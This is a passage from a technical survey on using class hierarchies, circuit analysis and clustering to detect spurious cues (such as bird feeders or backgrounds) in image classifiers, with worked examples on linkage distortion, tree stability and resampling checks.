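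The final layer's weights show why such a cue leaves so little trace. Suppose each class's row of weights has length 1, and training adds a component of size $a$ to the hummingbird's row, in a "feeder" direction that no other class uses. This divides every cosine between the hummingbird and another class by $\sqrt{1 + a^2}$. With $a = 0.5$, a cosine of 0.6 falls to 0.54, but the hummingbird's other cosines shrink by the same factor, so its closest class stays the same. If other garden birds also use the feeder direction, they move closer to the hummingbird, and the tree looks even more sensible.

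Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, found the link to feeders by looking inside the network. They studied vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and process them in a series of layers. For each transformer, they trained a second model, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce part of every layer's computation using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features respond to something recognisable, such as the wheels or windows of a school bus. A concept circuit is a graph of the features, with arrows for their influence on each other. The strength of the arrow from feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

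$$\hat w_{s \to t} = P(a_s > 0,\; a_t > 0)\; \Big(\sum_l d_s^{(l)}\Big) \cdot e_t$$

Here $d_s^{(l)}$ is the vector that $s$ adds to layer $l$, the sum runs over the layers between the two features, and $e_t$ is the pattern that activates $t$. The probability is the share of cases in which both features are active. Without it, two features that almost never occur together could still have a strong arrow between them.

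To check that the arrows matter, the researchers took 50 random ImageNet classes and replaced the ten most important features in each class's circuit with their average values. The table shows the mean accuracy.

| Network | Unchanged | Ten random features replaced | Ten most important features replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60% | 66% | 22% |
| DINO (trained without labels) | 76% | 73% | 62% |
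| Transformer trained on ImageNet labels | 70% | 66% | 44% |

They then searched for features that strongly influence a class but are rarely active in pictures of it. They combined pictures from three datasets so that the quirks of any one dataset wouldn't distort the counts. In the transformer trained on ImageNet labels, the search linked "hummingbird" to bird feeders and "freight car" to graffiti. Neuhaus and colleagues had already found both cues with a different method, which is good evidence that the links are real. But two classes are too few to tell how often the search works or how many false positives it produces.

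The search would probably also miss the cues that appear most consistently with a class. If nearly every picture of a hockey puck shows an ice rink, the features for rinks and pucks are almost always active together, and the method would count the rink as a legitimate feature of pucks. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), which extracts circuits with another method, reports that circuits for the same class differ from run to run, so repeating the analysis is also advisable.

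Chen and colleagues also tried to remove a bias. They used Waterbirds, a dataset of cut-out birds pasted onto photographs of land or water, in which most waterbirds are on water and most landbirds on land. They compared the circuits for the two backgrounds, kept the features that appeared in both, and replaced the rest with their average values. Accuracy for waterbirds on land rose from 48% to 71%, while accuracy for landbirds on land fell only from 98% to 95%. When they replaced random active features instead, accuracy for waterbirds on land fell to 22%. They don't report results for landbirds on water, which would show whether the classifier had just become more likely to answer "waterbird" for any bird.

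A longer list of classes would help class trees show biases that involve objects. A classifier with 21,000 classes, including bird feeders, might well place feeders near hummingbirds. But many other cues, such as autumn light or a photographer's watermark, are unlikely to be on any list of classes.

### Biases within a class

Waterbirds has only two classes, and a tree with two leaves has only one possible shape, so the tree looks the same whether the classifier recognises the birds or the backgrounds. Larger trees have the same limitation. Each class is a single leaf, which can't show that the classifier handles waterbirds well on water but badly on land.

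A tree with individual images as its leaves can show this. *UDIS* (Krishnakumar, Prabhu and colleagues, 2021) builds one by agglomerative clustering of the test images, using their features from the layer before the logits. It cuts the tree at the level where images are closest to their own cluster relative to the next one, with between 5 and 100 images per cluster. It keeps the clusters on which the classifier's accuracy is less than two-thirds of its overall accuracy. For each of these, it shows heatmaps of the regions that influenced the classifier's answers, next to a similar cluster on which the classifier did well.

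One of their classifiers judged whether people in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, were smiling, and was 92% accurate, so the cut-off was about 61%. In one cluster below the cut-off, the classifier had responded to an object above the person's head, and in another to the area around the collarbone. The researchers then trained a second classifier on data in which they had deliberately linked smiling to black hair. Its overall accuracy was 93%, but the heatmaps for its worst clusters centred on the hair. This result is more convincing because the researchers knew which bias to expect.

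Another classifier, which can give a picture several of 80 labels, gave the label "cup" to pictures of screens and "bed" to pictures of teddy bears. A class tree might have shown the link between beds and teddy bears, since both are labels in that dataset, but it could not have shown anything about smiling.

UDIS finds only biases that cause mistakes on the test images. Feeders probably help a classifier on ImageNet's own hummingbird pictures, so UDIS could miss a bias towards feeders too. Krishnakumar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and also that a cluster of mistakes may just contain difficult pictures.

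*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) builds the division into the classifier itself. Its neural classification tree starts with one node per class. After a first round of training, the tree sends the pictures it classified correctly to an "easy" branch of their class and the others to a "hard" branch, so a task with two classes has four leaves. It then learns to predict the branches.

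The idea is that networks tend to learn the simplest cue first. Suppose the background matches the bird in a share $\rho$ of the pictures, and the network's early answers follow the background except in a share $\varepsilon$. The share of mismatched pictures among its mistakes is then

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho + (1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

With $\rho = 0.95$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, mismatched pictures make up 72% of the hard branch, although they are only 5% of all pictures. If the network follows the background only 80% of the time, their share drops to 17%, and the hard branch is mostly ordinary pictures. The method therefore works best when the bias is strong and the network learns it early.

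In the experiments, the hard branches captured 82.2% of landbirds on water and 74.4% of waterbirds on land. In a CelebA hair-colour task, the hard branch for blond people captured 73.3% of the men, who are rare in that class. The result was weaker for photographs of skin lesions, where coloured patches appear mostly beside benign lesions. The hard branch captured 47.3% of the benign lesions without a patch.

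On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst subgroup was 88.0%, compared with 63.3% after ordinary training, and overall accuracy was 4.5 percentage points lower. On CelebA, accuracy on the worst subgroup was 86.1%, compared with 40.3%, and overall accuracy was 7.3 points lower.

A hard branch can contain most of a rare group and still consist mainly of other pictures. Waterbirds has 184 training pictures of landbirds on water and 3,498 of landbirds on land. At the reported rates, about 151 of the landbirds on water would reach the hard branch, and about 269 of the landbirds on land would miss the easy one. If most of those 269 also went to the hard branch, they would outnumber the rare pictures. Neural classification trees also require training a new model, so they can't be used to inspect an existing one.

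*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth et al., 2026) describes a method that does work on an existing classifier. The method cuts the pictures assigned to a class into patches and breaks down the network's responses to the patches into ten "concepts", such as bird bodies or open sea. For each misclassified picture, it calculates how the picture's features would have to change to correct the answer. A waterbird that the classifier missed still looks like a waterbird, so a correction that adds "sea" suggests that the classifier relies on the sea. A concept scores high if corrections tend to add it to missed members of the class and remove it from pictures wrongly assigned to the class.

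Suppressing the highest-scoring concepts without retraining raised accuracy on the worst subgroup by as much as 17.9 percentage points for Waterbirds and 10.4 for CelebA. On Waterbirds, the concepts clearly matched the backgrounds. On CelebA, their correlation with gender, the known bias, averaged only 0.16, so it is less clear what the researchers removed.

### One place for each class

The distance between two classes in a tree is the height of their lowest common ancestor. Of any three classes, two meet first, and the third then meets both of them at the same higher node. The third class is therefore equally far from the other two, so the two largest of the three distances are always equal. In symbols, for any classes $i$, $j$ and $k$,

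$$t(i,k) \le \max\big(t(i,j),\, t(j,k)\big)$$

Distances with this property are called ultrametric. *On the properties of α-unchaining single linkage hierarchical clustering* (2014) describes leaving such distances unchanged as a natural requirement for a clustering method. Real similarities between classes rarely have this property, because a class can resemble two others that don't resemble each other.

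Toucans may be an example. Filus and colleagues found a network that linked "toucan" to "green mamba", a snake, and suggested that it did so because both animals have green markings and appear in similar surroundings. A toucan also looks like a hornbill, which has a huge bill too, but a hornbill doesn't look much like a green snake. If the distances between these three classes were 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, every linkage rule would have to change at least one of the two largest, because a tree requires those two to be equal.

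| Pair | Original distance | Single linkage | Average linkage | Complete linkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toucan and hornbill | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Toucan and green mamba | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Hornbill and green mamba | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Single linkage puts the snake too close to the hornbill, complete linkage puts it too far from the toucan, and average linkage does some of both. The problem is much larger with a thousand classes, because the tree has only 999 merge heights to represent 499,500 distances. The same kind of distortion hid the association between flatfish and men.

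The usual measure of the distortion is the cophenetic correlation, the ordinary correlation between the original distances $d_{ij}$ and the tree distances $t_{ij}$ over all pairs:

$$c = \frac{\sum_{i<j} (d_{ij} - \bar d)(t_{ij} - \bar t)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<j} (d_{ij} - \bar d)^2 \, \sum_{i<j} (t_{ij} - \bar t)^2}}$$

A value of 1 means the tree preserves relative distances perfectly. In the toucan example, $c$ is 0.76 for all three linkage rules, although the rules place the snake differently. The values match because correlation ignores the overall scale, and each rule gives one short distance and two equal longer ones.

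A high value also doesn't guarantee that the tree keeps the interesting links. If a classifier separates animals from artifacts sharply, that division alone can produce a high correlation, and losing one link between a snake and a bird hardly changes it. Listing the pairs whose tree distance is much greater than their original distance is more useful, because it shows which similarities the tree hides. L2H doesn't provide merge heights, so for its trees one could use the size of the smallest branch containing both classes as the tree distance.

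Another solution is to use a graph or Kang and Lin's algorithm alongside the tree, so that the toucan can be next to both the hornbill and the snake.

### Whether the tree would come out the same again

Small changes in the distances can rearrange a tree. Suppose the green mamba is 0.40 from the toucan and 0.60 from the hornbill, and the distance between the two birds rises from 0.39 to 0.41. The toucan then merges first with the snake instead of the hornbill. With complete linkage, the tree distance between toucan and snake falls from 0.60 to 0.40, a change ten times as large as the original one. With average linkage, it falls from 0.50 to 0.40.

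Single linkage doesn't amplify changes in this way. *On Hamming-Lipschitz Type Stability of the Subdominant (Minmax) Ultrametric* (Mazumder, Roy and Rathore, 2026) summarises earlier proofs that no single-linkage tree distance changes by more than the largest change in the original distances. Average and complete linkage have no such guarantee. Single linkage's guarantee covers only the heights, though, and the toucan's first partner in the example still changes from a bird to a snake.

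Mazumder and colleagues also proved that changing one original distance can change a large share of the tree distances. Suppose a single-linkage tree has two branches of 500 classes each. All the merges within each branch are below 0.5, and the branches meet at 0.9. If an error reduces the distance between one class in the first branch and one in the second to 0.5, the branches now meet at 0.5. This changes the tree distance of all 250,000 pairs with one class in each branch, about half of all pairs.

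The test used trees of images from three datasets with ten classes each. Lengthening the 10% of links that separated the most pairs of images did far more damage than lengthening a random 10%. Most links had little effect on the rest of the tree, so it makes sense to check the few that connect large branches.

Single linkage is also known to join dissimilar classes through chains of similar ones. A husky can end up near a bobsled in the tree because the husky is close to the dogsled and the dogsled is close to the bobsled. When the tree is used to find biases, these misleading neighbours may outweigh the benefit of single linkage's stability.

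These differences matter most when the original distances are nearly equal, as they are after neural collapse. They also matter for L2H, and Palumbo and colleagues do not report checking whether the snow branch still appears with a different scoring rule or another sample of images. There may also be no single correct tree. In *Ultrametric Cluster Hierarchies*, Draganov, Weber and colleagues (2025) prove that many other trees can be computed quickly from one cluster tree, and they consider these trees equally meaningful.

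The broad structure is more dependable. Filus and Żarski compared the class similarities of a network trained on Mini-ImageNet with those of a different network trained on all thousand ImageNet classes. The ranges of values differed, but the overall pattern was the same.

Resampling is a simple way to check a particular grouping. One draws a new set of images at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and rebuilds the tree. After doing this perhaps a hundred times, one counts the share of trees that contain the grouping. A hundred runs of L2H on ImageNet take about 47 minutes, and the logits don't need to be recomputed. One should decide in advance what counts as the same grouping, for instance a snowmobile and a husky sharing a branch of at most twenty classes. An exact sequence of merges would probably fail the test even if the association were real.

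*PASM* (2026), a study of how people decide whether to evacuate before a hurricane, includes a check of this kind for ordinary clusters. The researchers repeated their clustering 20 times with different random seeds and compared which pairs of people ended up together. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of pairs grouped together in two runs, their agreement is

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The agreement was 0.82, above the study's 0.75 threshold for reliability. A harder test followed, with ten runs in which the division of the data also changed.

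Resampling the images shows only how much the tree depends on which images went into it. To find out whether the grouping also depends on the network's random starting point, one has to train the network again, which takes a lot of computation for ImageNet. A stable grouping can still be misleading. If nearly all dogsled pictures contain dogs, the same will be true in nearly every resample.

### The model or the data

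If several networks produce the same odd grouping, the cause is probably in the images or labels they share. The tree then gives little help in choosing between the networks. Wang and colleagues found that spurious gaps followed a similar pattern in 89 models, and the distances between classes seem to do the same.

Bersch and colleagues averaged class distances over ten ImageNet networks, and these distances predicted the fall in accuracy on unsuitable backgrounds in all 35 models the team tested, including CLIP. Distances from simple classifiers trained on the features of three other networks gave the same decline, but distances based on CLIP's text did not. The common structure therefore seems to come more from learning to tell the ImageNet classes apart than from the design of any one network.

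The shared cue can be very superficial. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) trained three quite different networks to guess which of several large collections a photograph came from. All three confused the same collections with each other, mostly those whose images had similar resolutions. They did best on YFCC, whose images vary little in resolution, and worst on DataComp and LAION, whose resolutions vary widely and overlap. The paper doesn't claim that resolution is the only cause. Still, a tree of these collections might seem to show how similar their contents are when it mainly reflected image resolution, and all three networks would produce the same tree.

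*The Triangle of Similarity* (2026) compares how networks represent pictures internally and concludes that the type of network is the main predictor of similarity. Transformers resembled other transformers, even ones trained for different purposes, more than they resembled convolutional networks. These results are compatible with similar class trees, because two networks can represent individual pictures differently and still have difficulty separating the same classes, but they suggest that class trees leave out a lot of what distinguishes models. For example, a class tree can't show the difference Chen and colleagues found between CLIP, whose strongest connections were between deep layers, and DINO, whose strongest connections were between shallow and middle layers.

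Comparing two model designs by their trees is still possible, but it requires training several copies of each from different random starting points and measuring how much the trees differ. If trees from the same design differ as much as trees from different designs, they can't help in choosing between the designs. Every copy has to be trained on the same images, or a difference in the data could be mistaken for a difference in design.

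The influence of the data helps someone auditing a dataset. A grouping that appears in many networks points to pictures worth inspecting, and correcting them could help every model later trained on the dataset. Fröhlich and colleagues used their confusion graphs in this way and concluded that more varied pictures could correct the network's reliance on autumn colours. That would mean adding pictures of green maples and red oaks to CIFAR-100. For ImageNet, if snow turns out to explain the snow branch, it would mean adding pictures of snowmobiles in showrooms and huskies on grass.
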